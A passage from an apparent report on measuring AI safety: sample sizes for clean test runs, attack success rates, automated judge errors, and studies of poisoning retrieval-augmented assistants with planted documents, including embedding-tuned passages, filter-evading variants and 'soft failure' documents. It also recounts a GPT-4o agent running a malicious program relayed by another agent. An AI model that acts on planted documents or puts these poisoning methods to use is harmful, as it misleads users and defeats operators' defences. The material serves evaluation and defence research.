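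Kaur's main example is AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If a model passes all 520, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. A model with a true failure rate of 1% would pass them all only 0.5% of the time, so the clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. A model with a rate of 0.1% would pass them all 59% of the time. The likelihood ratio between 0.1% and 0.05% is 0.77, so passing all 520 prompts does little to distinguish those two rates.

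The table gives the number of clean, independent trials that Kaur calculates for stronger claims.

| Claim | Rate of 1% | Rate of 0.1% | Rate of 0.01% | Rate of 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of elevated risk fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A system with this rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
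| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

How large a shift the agency needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. If releasing an unsafe system is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds of elevated risk are O₀, the likelihood ratio must fall to 1/(L × O₀). If the agency considers a leaked address a hundred times worse than a month's delay and starts from even odds, it needs a ratio of 1/100, which corresponds to the last row of the table.

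Two theorems follow from the same arithmetic. Let N be the largest number of independent trials that anyone can afford, τ the likelihood ratio they need to reach, and r the acceptable rate as a fraction of the elevated one. The boundary lies at about

p = −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

With the number of trials a tester can run, a test that finds no failures can meet the required standard only for failure rates above this value, however varied its prompts. If the standard is only that the odds fall by half, the boundary is about one failure in 72,000 for a tester who can run 100,000 trials, and about one in 216 for an agency that can run 300.

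Setting the acceptable failure rate at zero, instead of at half the rate being tested for, would only halve the required number of trials. For a failure that occurs once in a million attempts, that is still too many to be practical. The assumption that trials are independent and either pass or fail matters more. Kaur describes the mathematics as elementary and says the most important open question is how adaptive testing affects these limits.

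Kaur also compares a clean run with a run that contains one failure. With 520 prompts, the two carry equal evidence at a rate of 0.133%. At 1%, the clean run is stronger by a factor of 1.4, but a single failure can also count in the system's favour, since a system with that rate should have failed about five times. This applies only to questions about rates. If the agency wants to know whether the assistant can ever reveal a protected address, one reproduced failure is enough to show that it can, but no number of clean trials can rule it out.

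Kaur audited eight public test suites, with between 250 and 2,100 items each. Seven have the 299 items needed to make a false pass unlikely for a model that fails 1% of the time. Detecting that one model fails half as often as another takes more items. If the worse model fails 8% of the time, half of the suites are large enough to detect this reliably, but at 1% none is. At 1%, the chance of detecting the difference ranged from 15% to 59%, and raising it to 80% would take 3,679 prompts for each model. Kaur assumed these failure rates and took only the number of items from each suite. One suite measures needless refusals and another consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit is therefore a useful check on sample sizes, but it can't rank the suites by quality.

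### Why a whole campaign counts as one trial

All these counts depend on what a trial is. In a fixed suite, it is usually a prompt. If an expert spends a day attacking the assistant with a hundred probes, each based on the last reply, the probes are not independent, so Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different tester who knows nothing about the first campaign. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting the hundred probes as a hundred trials.

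A single human red-team campaign can provide as much evidence as thousands of prompts. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign succeeds against an unsafe system and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If the campaign fails, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, the ratio is 1/9. A fixed suite would need roughly 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 0.1%.

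If testers have a 90% chance of breaking into a system whether it is safe or unsafe, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a campaign that fails to break in provides no evidence about the system's safety. The attack success rate alone doesn't show this problem, because it leaves out how often the same method succeeds against acceptable systems.

These percentages are illustrative, and an agency would have to measure its own. To estimate q₁, it needs a positive control, which is a system with a known weakness. It could use the old version that repeated the false twelve-week limit and measure how often testers who don't know about the fault find it. Estimating q₀ is harder because someone first has to identify an acceptable system.

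A few campaigns without a successful attack establish very little unless measurements show that the testers would have found a serious weakness if there had been one. After five such campaigns, the usual 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that the next one succeeds is 45%. Likelihood ratios support a much stronger conclusion, but only with those measurements.

### What to report with a clean result

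Kaur sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about deployment, and a large enough sample meets only one of them. The test inputs must also represent what the system will encounter in use, and passing must reflect general resistance rather than familiarity with the test's wording. A model that has learned to recognise the agency's 12 templates could pass all 300 trials and still obey an instruction written in a different template.

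Evaluators using Kaur's reporting template first describe the type of harm, the threat model, the procedure, and what counts as a trial. They then report the exact numbers of trials and failures, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation within groups, and an upper bound with and without an adjustment for that correlation. They also give q₁, q₀, the likelihood ratio they achieved and the one they needed, and results on reworded and unfamiliar attacks. Finally, they state the strongest claim the design supports and whether the failure may be too rare for any feasible test to detect.

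Most of this takes no extra work to report. Yet in a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. The agency could report that it found no failures in 300 letters, made from 12 templates with 25 variants each. It would give an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.0% if the trials were independent and 2.0% at an assumed correlation of 0.1, and state that it had not tried the letters on a system known to be weak. Both bounds also assume that the judge's verdicts are correct.

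### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close the assistant came to failing. One letter may have no chance of misleading the assistant while another would succeed once in 200 sessions, yet the assistant will usually pass a single trial with either. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this difference and use it to predict failures that have not yet happened.

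The researchers estimate the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to each query, either by sampling many responses or by reading the probability the model assigns to a particular text. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the riskiest queries this score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries, so they fit a line and extend it.

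Suppose that in a test of 1,000 letters, one in a hundred has at least a 0.01% chance of working, and the riskiest has a 0.1% chance. With one session per letter, the test would very probably find no failures. On the straight-line assumption, ln(1/p) shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in letters. Here it falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. The next two steps give 5.18 and 3.89, so the riskiest of 10,000 letters would have about a 0.6% chance of working, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%.

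Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That share was 72% across all the sizes they tried. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

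The method works only if the test queries and the later ones come from the same source, and the experiments assumed that attackers don't adapt. For the riskiest query, the researchers simulated deployments of at most 90,000 queries, far fewer than the billions that popular systems receive. Ten data points are also few, and a different sample of queries can change the slope of the line.

Kaur's limit applies to independent pass-or-fail trials, so these forecasts don't refute it. Jones and colleagues get further by collecting more information from each query and assuming a shape for the part of the curve they can't see. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that such estimates have no theoretical guarantee. Their own method gives a guaranteed lower limit on the chance that one fixed prompt produces harm, which can prove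 that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to make rare failures easier to sample, by sampling from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and then reweighting the results to match the original. With 500 samples, this can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 for a given query. The method requires altering the model's internal activity, which an agency that rents a model usually can't do.

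In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model produces rare behavior, using only its replies. They split a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if a tenth of prompts reach a first level of severity, and a tenth of those reach the next, one prompt in a hundred reaches both. They used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive output. But they generated the prompts artificially, and they caution against reading the results as rates in real use.

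Even a huge sample of real conversations can lead testers to underestimate failures or miss them entirely. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used a model awaiting release to regenerate replies to past ChatGPT conversations. Their predicted rates for known kinds of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates, but the worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. They also acknowledge that a million simulated conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million; the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

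These forecasts are useful for deciding where to look next. If the scores of the riskiest letters climb steeply, the agency has reason to delay the launch even after a clean test. A reassuring forecast deserves less trust, because the applicants who worry the agency most will change their letters until something works. Kaur recommends that for failures below the boundary, developers stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence. For example, the agency could keep files with protected addresses out of the assistant's corpus, which an engineer can verify by inspecting the index.

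## What an attack success rate measures

Most red-team tests find failures, and testers usually sum them up as an attack success rate. Suppose one supplier tells the agency that attacks on its assistant succeed 4% of the time, and a rival reports 9%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that figures like these often don't show which system is safer.

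An attack success rate estimates the chance that attacks of some kind will succeed, just as the survival rate in a medical trial estimates the survival rate among future patients. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated the estimand. The chance of success depends on which answers count as a success, what mix of goals the attackers have, and what access and resources they have. The threat model should specify all of these. The chance also depends on how testers combine several attempts at one goal into a single result.

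An attack success rate is usually the share of goals the attackers achieved, although the name suggests the share of attacks that worked. Suppose the agency's testers pursue ten goals with 20 letters each, and 14 of the 200 letters work, spread over four goals. By this measure, the attack success rate is 40%, even though only 7% of the letters worked.

Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make rates comparable. Conceptual coherence means that it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities. Measurement validity means that each rate measures its quantity accurately. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled.

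### One try against the best of 392

Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG, an established attack. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. For each request, the researchers took eight replies at each of 49 settings, and a scoring program chose the most promising of the 392 replies to be judged. For GCG, which adds a specially computed string to the request, they took only one reply.

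A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the 89% success rate is weak evidence that the method is better than GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest making the comparison fairer by also giving GCG 392 tries, using the strings it produces on the way to its final one.

They also reran the experiment with 49 replies per request at every setting. On the 13B model, a single reply succeeded about 20% of the time at nearly all settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose as the replies became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is enough when the attacker has 49 tries.

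In another experiment, they sent Llama 2 7B Chat 160 unmodified requests from Chu and colleagues' comparison of 17 attack methods. With 50 tries per request and highly random sampling, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best method in the original comparison had scored 88% with about 50 tries, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable. But anyone who claims that a sophisticated attack works should first show that it succeeds more often than sending the unmodified request 50 times.

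The agency's threat model determines how many tries to count. If an applicant can upload five letters, the useful figure is the chance that at least one of the five succeeds. A supplier's single-try rate will usually understate that chance, and a best-of-392 rate will greatly overstate it.

The meaning of an attack success rate depends as much on the requests tested as on the attempts made. Some of Chu and colleagues' "harmful" requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. Answering would clearly have broken the policy in one case and clearly not in two, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on these requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe. Similarly, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) note in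 *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* that an attack success rate for a banking chatbot can mislead if the test questions have nothing to do with banking.

### What judge errors do to the rate

Even with the right goals and number of tries, the rate depends on the judge. Let a be the true success rate. Let TPR (the true positive rate) be the share of real successes that the judge detects, and FPR (the false positive rate) the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The judge's count includes both, so on average

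reported rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Suppose attacks on the agency's assistant succeed 1% of the time, and the judge detects 90% of successes but wrongly flags 2% of failed attacks as successes. In 10,000 trials, the judge would detect 90 of the 100 successes and flag 198 of the 9,900 failed attacks. The agency would report 288 successes, or 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of them would be false alarms.

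*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that judge errors make low rates look higher and high rates look lower. With this judge, false positives and false negatives cancel at a true rate of about 17%. Most systems that anyone would consider buying should be well below that, so the judge makes them look worse than they are.

A judge's errors can distort some assistants' reported rates more than others'. Suppose a second assistant also has a true rate of 1%, but often mentions a false rule to warn the caseworker about it. If this raises the judge's false-alarm rate to 6%, the reported rate is 6.8%, more than twice the first assistant's. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. Because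 the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, they recommend reporting its error rates separately for each system and attack method.

Changing the judge can reverse the ranking of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet with a judge based on ChatGPT.

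Best-of-many scoring makes false alarms much more damaging. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, independently each time, an attack that never works still has a 64% chance of at least one recorded success in 50 tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a comparison in which the attack that relied on generating many replies had the highest success rate until the researchers corrected for false alarms, and then had the lowest.

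### Correcting the rate

An agency that knows its judge's error rates can solve the equation for a. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the result, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, in this form:

a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the agency, (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) recovers the true 1%. To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to mark a sample of the answers it has marked. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for the limited size of both this sample and the test. When the true rate is low, nearly all the uncertainty comes from estimating the false-alarm rate. If people check 200 failed attacks, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, slightly more than the true rate itself, even if the judge marks a million answers.

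If the same people had marked 200 randomly chosen answers and ignored the model judge, the standard error would have been 0.7 points. Lee and colleagues found that a corrected model judge has the greatest advantage over human marking when the true rate is near 50%. None of the seven judges they examined was accurate enough to have any advantage on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes on chatbot replies.

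The agency can remove the false alarms more simply by having people read all 288 flagged answers and keep the 90 real successes. This won't find the ten successes that the judge missed, which are among the 9,712 answers it passed.

Comparing two systems requires more care, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models' accuracy on biology questions. The first model was actually better by 4.8 percentage points, but one judge's raw verdicts made it look worse by 12.7. Correcting both models with the same error rates made it look worse by 33 points. With separate error rates for each model, the same formula gave an interval too wide to be useful. An alternative method that also used separate human labels correctly put the first model ahead, but by about 15 points. In such cases, Fiedler advises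 weakening the claim rather than picking the correction that gives the most favourable answer.

When a test finds no successful attacks, the main concern is that the judge missed some. The 1% upper bound from the agency's 300 letters applies only to successes the judge would detect. If it detects 90% of them, the bound on all successes rises only to 1.1%. But *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with people on 596 answers to harmful requests, and three general-purpose models detected between 6% and 65% of the answers that people considered harmful. With a 6% detection rate, the agency's bound would be about 17%. A classifier built for the task detected 97%, though about one in six of its flags was wrong. The agency could test its own judge by adding known failures to the answers it grades, such as old answers that gave the limit abroad as twelve weeks.

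*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports even worse results, with judges performing close to chance on a set split equally between harmful and harmless answers. But people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged, which left out most of the plain refusals. The result suggests that judges are unreliable on difficult cases, but it probably understates how well they do on a whole test.

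### Judging answers that come from documents

People can often judge an ordinary chatbot's response to a dangerous request from the reply alone, but when an assistant answers from documents, they also have to compare the answer with its source. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied this comparison in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, using answers from 45 entries to a research evaluation. People and GPT-4o separately rated whether a cited passage fully, partly or not at all supported a sentence, and their ratings agreed on 56% of 6,742 sentence-passage pairs. GPT-4o was more lenient, rating 1,211 pairs as "no support", compared with 2,338 for people.

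Some of the human judges also made mistakes, such as overlooking a supporting statement in the middle of a passage. Another person re-marked a sample of their disagreements with GPT-4o, siding with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first person 31%. In a separate part of the study, people saw GPT-4o's verdict before giving their own, and agreement rose to 72%, though part of that increase may be deference to the model. Despite the disagreements, GPT-4o and the people ranked the 45 entries in a similar order, so a judge can be useful for ranking systems even if its scores are too high or too low.

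*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found better agreement. Three model judges matched a person on 90% to 95% of 101 claims, while two people matched each other on 88% of a different set of 49. The 101 claims were balanced between those that one of the judges had marked supported and those it had marked unsupported, so agreement might differ on an ordinary mix of claims.

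An answer can accurately repeat a letter that is false, so the judge also needs the official guidance to recognise "twelve weeks" as a failure. It must then distinguish an assistant that repeats the false limit from one that replies, "A letter on file says twelve weeks, but the guidance says four." A program that only searches for "twelve weeks" would count both as successful attacks.

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) gave an assistant 100 questions, with one false passage planted for each, and scored the same answers in two ways. Text search counted 60 successful attacks both with and without a defence. A model that judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim counted 35 without the defence and 11 with it. Text search also attributed 20 new failures to the defence, but the researchers read those answers and found that only six endorsed the false claim. The other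 14 mentioned it while questioning or rejecting it.

A model judge is therefore a clear improvement on text search here, although it has trouble with some answers. In a check of 100 outputs, Dahal and Xiong's judge agreed with people on 64 of the 69 cases where it gave a definite verdict on endorsement. Overall agreement was 69 out of 100 when its "uncertain" verdicts were counted as disagreements. Agreement on whether the answer was correct was only 50 out of 98. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) describes a judge that counts hedged phrases such as "some studies suggest" as endorsement when people do not, which may inflate the attack success rate. Judges may also miss successful attacks. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), a majority of three researchers saw successful poisoning in seven of the 97 answers where the judge found none. The paper also warns that the judge and the researchers may make the same errors, which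 comparing their verdicts cannot reveal.

Better judges can't settle whether a partial failure should count as a successful attack. An assistant might withhold a protected address but name the town, which may be enough to cause harm to a person hiding from a former partner. Studies of planted instructions face the same question when an assistant partly obeys. In *PISmith* (2026), the judge agreed with two people on 196 of 200 answers, and in all four disagreements it had accepted a partial or ambiguous result as a success. *INFUSE* (2026), a test of AI agents, counts an attack as successful if it changed what the agent did or decided to do, even if the resulting action was partial or unsuccessful. The same behaviour could therefore raise the success rate in one study and not in the other. Before it sees any results, the agency has to decide whether naming the town counts as a successful attack.

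Using several judges can help. In *INFUSE*, a committee of models agreed with the human consensus slightly more than the people agreed with one another, while a single judge missed a substantial share of the successful attacks. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which judges were wrong despite being nearly unanimous, so people should still check some of the answers even when the judges agree.

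### When one failure is enough

Chouldechova and colleagues acknowledge that much red-teaming is done to find problems nobody had thought of and to prove that a failure can happen, rather than to measure anything. Their argument applies when someone turns the results into rates and compares them.

Engineers could have started repairing the failure with the planted letter and its twelve-week limit after one reproduced case, without knowing how a rival product would have performed. They do need a person to confirm the failure against the agency's written definition, because a single flagged answer may be a false alarm from the judge.

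## Laboratory experiments with planted documents

A success rate also depends on where in the system the test begins. A letter that an applicant uploads can mislead a caseworker only if the search returns it, the filters let it through and the model acts on it. The chance of success is the product of three rates, each measured on the letters that got past the stage before:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(passes the filters) × P(acted on)

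Suppose the search returns the letter for 5% of the targeted questions, half of the returned copies pass the filters, and the model acts on 40% of those that reach it. The attack then succeeds 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 1% of the time. If the applicant makes the search return the letter every time, the success rate rises to 20% with the same filters and model.

Testers who paste the hostile document into the model's input skip the first two stages, so they would report 40% in both cases. Testers who start from the upload portal and keep full records can calculate all three rates from the same trials. The public LLMail-Inject email competition tracked similar steps separately.

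### Getting a hostile document into the search results

Chang and colleagues measured the first stage on 11 public collections, ranging from 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. They took 100 questions from each collection, planted one document per question, and checked whether it appeared among the top five results. Each planted document contained an instruction to answer "Yes" to any question. The search never returned these documents in their original form. The researchers then used an automated procedure to add tokens that brought each document's embedding closer to its question's. With five to ten added tokens, the search returned the planted document almost every time on seven of the collections. On two harder ones, about 15 tokens usually brought the rate above 80%.

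The attack was harder when genuine documents closely matched the question, but large collections were no safer than small ones. On MS MARCO, a collection of web passages, the fifth-best genuine result had a similarity to the question of about 0.82 where the attack failed and 0.75 where it succeeded. At the agency, a planted letter would therefore be less likely to succeed on a question that a dozen circulars discuss than on one that a single old guidance note covers.

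The result for unaltered text shouldn't reassure the agency much, because the hostile document was unrelated to the questions, whereas a letter about a trip abroad already resembles a caseworker's question about one. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, included a test closer to the agency's situation. For each question, they planted five false but relevant passages, not adjusted for the search, among 5.2 million Wikipedia passages. Three language models gave the attacker's answer to 85% to 90% of 100 questions. Passages built only to rank highly succeeded 2% to 8% of the time, so a high rank is of little use to an attacker unless the text contains something for the model to repeat.

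Chang and colleagues tested all 11 collections with one small embedding model and compared eight models on only one collection, a set of 58,000 financial documents. The attack achieved near-perfect retrieval on all eight, including commercial models, but only when the planted document's words were chosen with the model under attack. Words chosen with a small Qwen model got the document into the results of OpenAI's model only 10% of the time. Words chosen with OpenAI's model worked better on other models, with an average success rate of 74% across the models tested. An applicant who doesn't know which embedding model the agency uses is at a disadvantage, but a good guess would remove that disadvantage.

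The researchers also tested how planted documents affected the systems' final output. In a question-answering system, a single planted document made most of the 11 language models reply "Yes" on nearly every collection. In a second experiment, an assistant answered ten ordinary questions about one employee's mailbox from the Enron email archive, with one planted email per question. The email got a single agent based on GPT-4o to run a malicious program in 2% to 4% of runs, but the rate reached 80% when several agents based on the same model shared the work. Chang and colleagues suggest that the agent that ran the program treated the request as trustworthy because it came from another agent, and never received the email itself.

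The mailbox experiment also shows that multiplying rates from separate studies can mislead. GPT-4o mini ran the program 4% of the time when the researchers gave it the hostile text directly, but 26% of the time when the search had to find the email first, because the emails that were easier to find were also more effective. Ten questions are too few to fix either rate precisely, but a test that starts at the model's input can clearly overestimate or underestimate how often an attack succeeds.

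These experiments used only embedding search. Many products combine it with keyword search or add a reranker, which is a second model that reads the question alongside each retrieved passage and reorders the results. Chang and colleagues tested neither and acknowledge that both might weaken the attack.

### One poisoning attack in different settings

*TRIS* (2026) credits PoisonedRAG, an attack first published in 2024, with the first systematic demonstration of knowledge poisoning against these assistants. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants passages that match the question and support the false answer. PoisonedRAG's best-known result, given in the survey by Xu and colleagues, is a 97% success rate on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. The attacker knew each question in advance and planted five passages for it.

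Researchers now use PoisonedRAG as a baseline for newer attacks, so we can see how much its results depend on the setting. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) ran it with and without splitting documents into passages and reranking them, two ordinary steps in a working product. Chen and colleagues ran it with and without filters, and *ToxicRAG* limited it to one planted document per question.

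| Source | Setting | Success rate of PoisonedRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, on the original test | Natural Questions, five planted passages per question | 97% |
| Nie and colleagues | Natural Questions, embedding search only | 86–93% |
| Nie and colleagues | Natural Questions, with splitting and a reranker | 12–15% |
| Chen and colleagues | HotpotQA, five planted passages per question, no filter | 89–91% |
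| Chen and colleagues | The same, with either of two filters that group similar passages | 2–4% |
| *ToxicRAG* | Three much-reduced collections, one planted document per question | 22–46% |

The studies used different language models and different rules for counting a success, so the fairest comparisons are between rows from the same source. Even those differ so widely that a supplier could accurately quote the 2% figure for the same attack for which a critic quotes 97%.

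Nie and colleagues attribute the fall in their results to software splitting the planted documents. One fragment may match the question while another contains the false answer, and the reranker ranks passages higher if they answer the question by themselves. The researchers then designed an attack for the whole system, and it succeeded 92% to 96% of the time on the same questions. They assumed that the attacker had a similar reranker to practise on, or could at least see the reranker's scores.

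Splitting may protect the agency less than these results suggest. Nie and colleagues used passages of 128 to 512 characters. The best fragment of a typical PoisonedRAG document kept only 32% of the whole document's similarity to the question at 128 characters and roughly 70% at 512. The agency's passages are 800 tokens long, several times the largest size in the experiment, so a planted paragraph would usually stay in one piece.

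Filters varied just as widely. The two that reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate to 2–4% look for groups of similar passages, which an attacker creates by writing five versions of the same false claim. Two other published defences, ReliabilityRAG and RAGDefender, left the rate between 87% and 96%. The claim that an assistant "filters retrieved content" is therefore almost useless without the name of the filter and a test of it. Chen and colleagues' attack, designed with similarity filters in mind, succeeded 20% to 47% of the time against the two filters that had worked.

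One of their experiments isolates the filter stage. The share of planted passages that got past the filter rose from 43% to 91% when the passages were less similar to one another. Without any defence, the attack succeeded about 93% to 95% of the time with either kind of passage, so a test on an unprotected copy would not have revealed this difference.

Planted falsehoods also succeeded more often than planted instructions. In the undefended system, PoisonedRAG's false passages succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with 41% to 59% for passages with explicit commands. Training a model to ignore commands would therefore not stop the more successful attack.

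*ToxicRAG* tests an attacker who can add only one document per question, which is closer to an applicant's position. Its own attack presents the false answer as an update to established knowledge and succeeded 61% to 91% of the time. But the researchers searched only a small part of each collection. For Natural Questions, the index held 100 planted documents and only 115 to 127 genuine passages, and the search returned at least one planted document for every question. In the largest index, with 9,139 genuine passages, it did so for 66% of questions. The researchers acknowledge that their results don't apply to the full collections, which contain millions of documents. The experiment is good evidence that one persuasive document can change an answer once the model has it, but weak evidence that the search would find that document among the agency's 160,000 passages.

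### Answers that sound helpful and say nothing

An attacker may succeed by making the assistant's answer too vague to use, without getting it to repeat a lie. If a planted letter says that sources disagree about the limit abroad, the assistant might answer that the rules are complex and depend on circumstances, and that the caseworker should consult the relevant authorities. The caseworker would learn nothing from this answer and would probably blame the guidance.

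Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, call this a soft failure. They started with 100 questions from each of three collections and kept those that the assistant answered well without interference, usually 70 to 95 of each 100. A program then wrote one document per question and revised it repeatedly until the answers became vague. A model scored each answer's usefulness from 1 to 5. Scores from 2 to 3.5 counted as soft failures, and lower scores as refusals or similar breakdowns.

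Across three open models, the attack produced soft failures on 80% to 98% of questions and refusals on no more than 15%. Older attacks were easier to notice. For example, planted instructions made Llama 2 7B refuse or break down 79% of the time on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts. Standard classifiers that look for refusals or harmful content detected practically none of the soft failures, and an agency that monitors only its refusal rate would miss them too.

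A planted document can spoil an answer by confusing the model or by pushing a good passage out of the top five. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues let the search return six passages during attacks, so that the planted document didn't displace any of the usual five. The soft failures therefore came from the document's content. In the agency's product, where the number of passages stays at ten, a planted letter could do both kinds of damage. Even when the search in the experiments returned ten passages, the attack still succeeded on 92% to 99% of the Natural Questions set.

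The program needed the assistant's replies to revise the documents, and applicants can't see what appears on a caseworker's screen. But documents written against Llama 2 7B also caused soft failures, unchanged, in 67% of cases with GPT-4.1 mini and 71% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. An applicant could therefore practise on one model and attack another. The same judge model guided the revisions and scored the final answers, so some documents may have scored well by exploiting the judge's quirks. Zhang and colleagues report that other judges and a human check supported their results.

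### Unsafe answers from safe documents

Unlike the experiments above, those of An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* tested how retrieval affects a model's safety when nobody has planted a document. They asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions in three ways: alone, with five retrieved paragraphs and an instruction to use only those, and with the paragraphs and permission to use the model's own knowledge as well. The paragraphs came from a keyword search of English Wikipedia, split into 20 million pieces. Another model, Llama Guard 2, judged whether each answer was safe.

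Eight of the eleven models changed markedly with retrieval, mostly for the worse. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. It was vulnerable in seven of the 16 categories of harm without retrieval and in all 16 with it. Allowing it to use its own knowledge made little difference.

Dangerous information in Wikipedia accounts for only a small part of the increase. The researchers found harmful answers in 5.3% of the sets of retrieved paragraphs. The table shows how often several models gave unsafe answers when the paragraphs were safe and when they were unsafe.

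| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |

An unsafe document is more likely than a safe one to lead to an unsafe answer, but safe documents are so much more common that they accounted for 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers. An and colleagues read a sample of these answers and found two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose, such as drawing on an article about how police track vehicles to advise someone on avoiding pursuit. At other times it added dangerous details from its training, even though it had been told to use only the documents.

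Even one retrieved document changed the models' behaviour, and more documents tended to make it worse. The researchers suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful questions asked directly, and that a request to summarise documents looks like a different task. The experiment supports this explanation but doesn't establish it, because they didn't examine what happened inside the models.

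Gemma 7B, an apparent exception, had a low rate of unsafe answers partly because it was bad at answering from documents. On harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved paragraphs, it answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22%. It often replied that the paragraphs contained nothing relevant.

The study also tested whether attacks on a bare model still work after retrieval is added. It used two automated methods to search for extra text that would make Llama 3 8B answer 50 questions it had refused. Most of the text that worked on the model alone failed once documents were present. Repeating the process with a fixed set of documents in place produced more effective attacks, but they weakened when the system retrieved documents again, because the extra text changed which documents it returned.

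The agency therefore can't use a model supplier's safety results to predict how often its assistant will give unsafe answers or which attacks will work on it. The results can help it choose a model, because the ranking from safest to least safe stayed mostly the same with retrieval, apart from Gemma. But the agency has to measure the rate of unsafe answers itself, with its own documents and instructions.

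The agency also needs its own definition of "unsafe". The 16 categories include unauthorised legal practice and tailored financial advice, but An and colleagues note that answering legal questions may be proper when the corpus consists of statutes. Much of what a caseworker asks about housing support could fall into those categories. All eleven models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to what the agency would find with a model it can buy now.

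### Real questions, access rights and newer models

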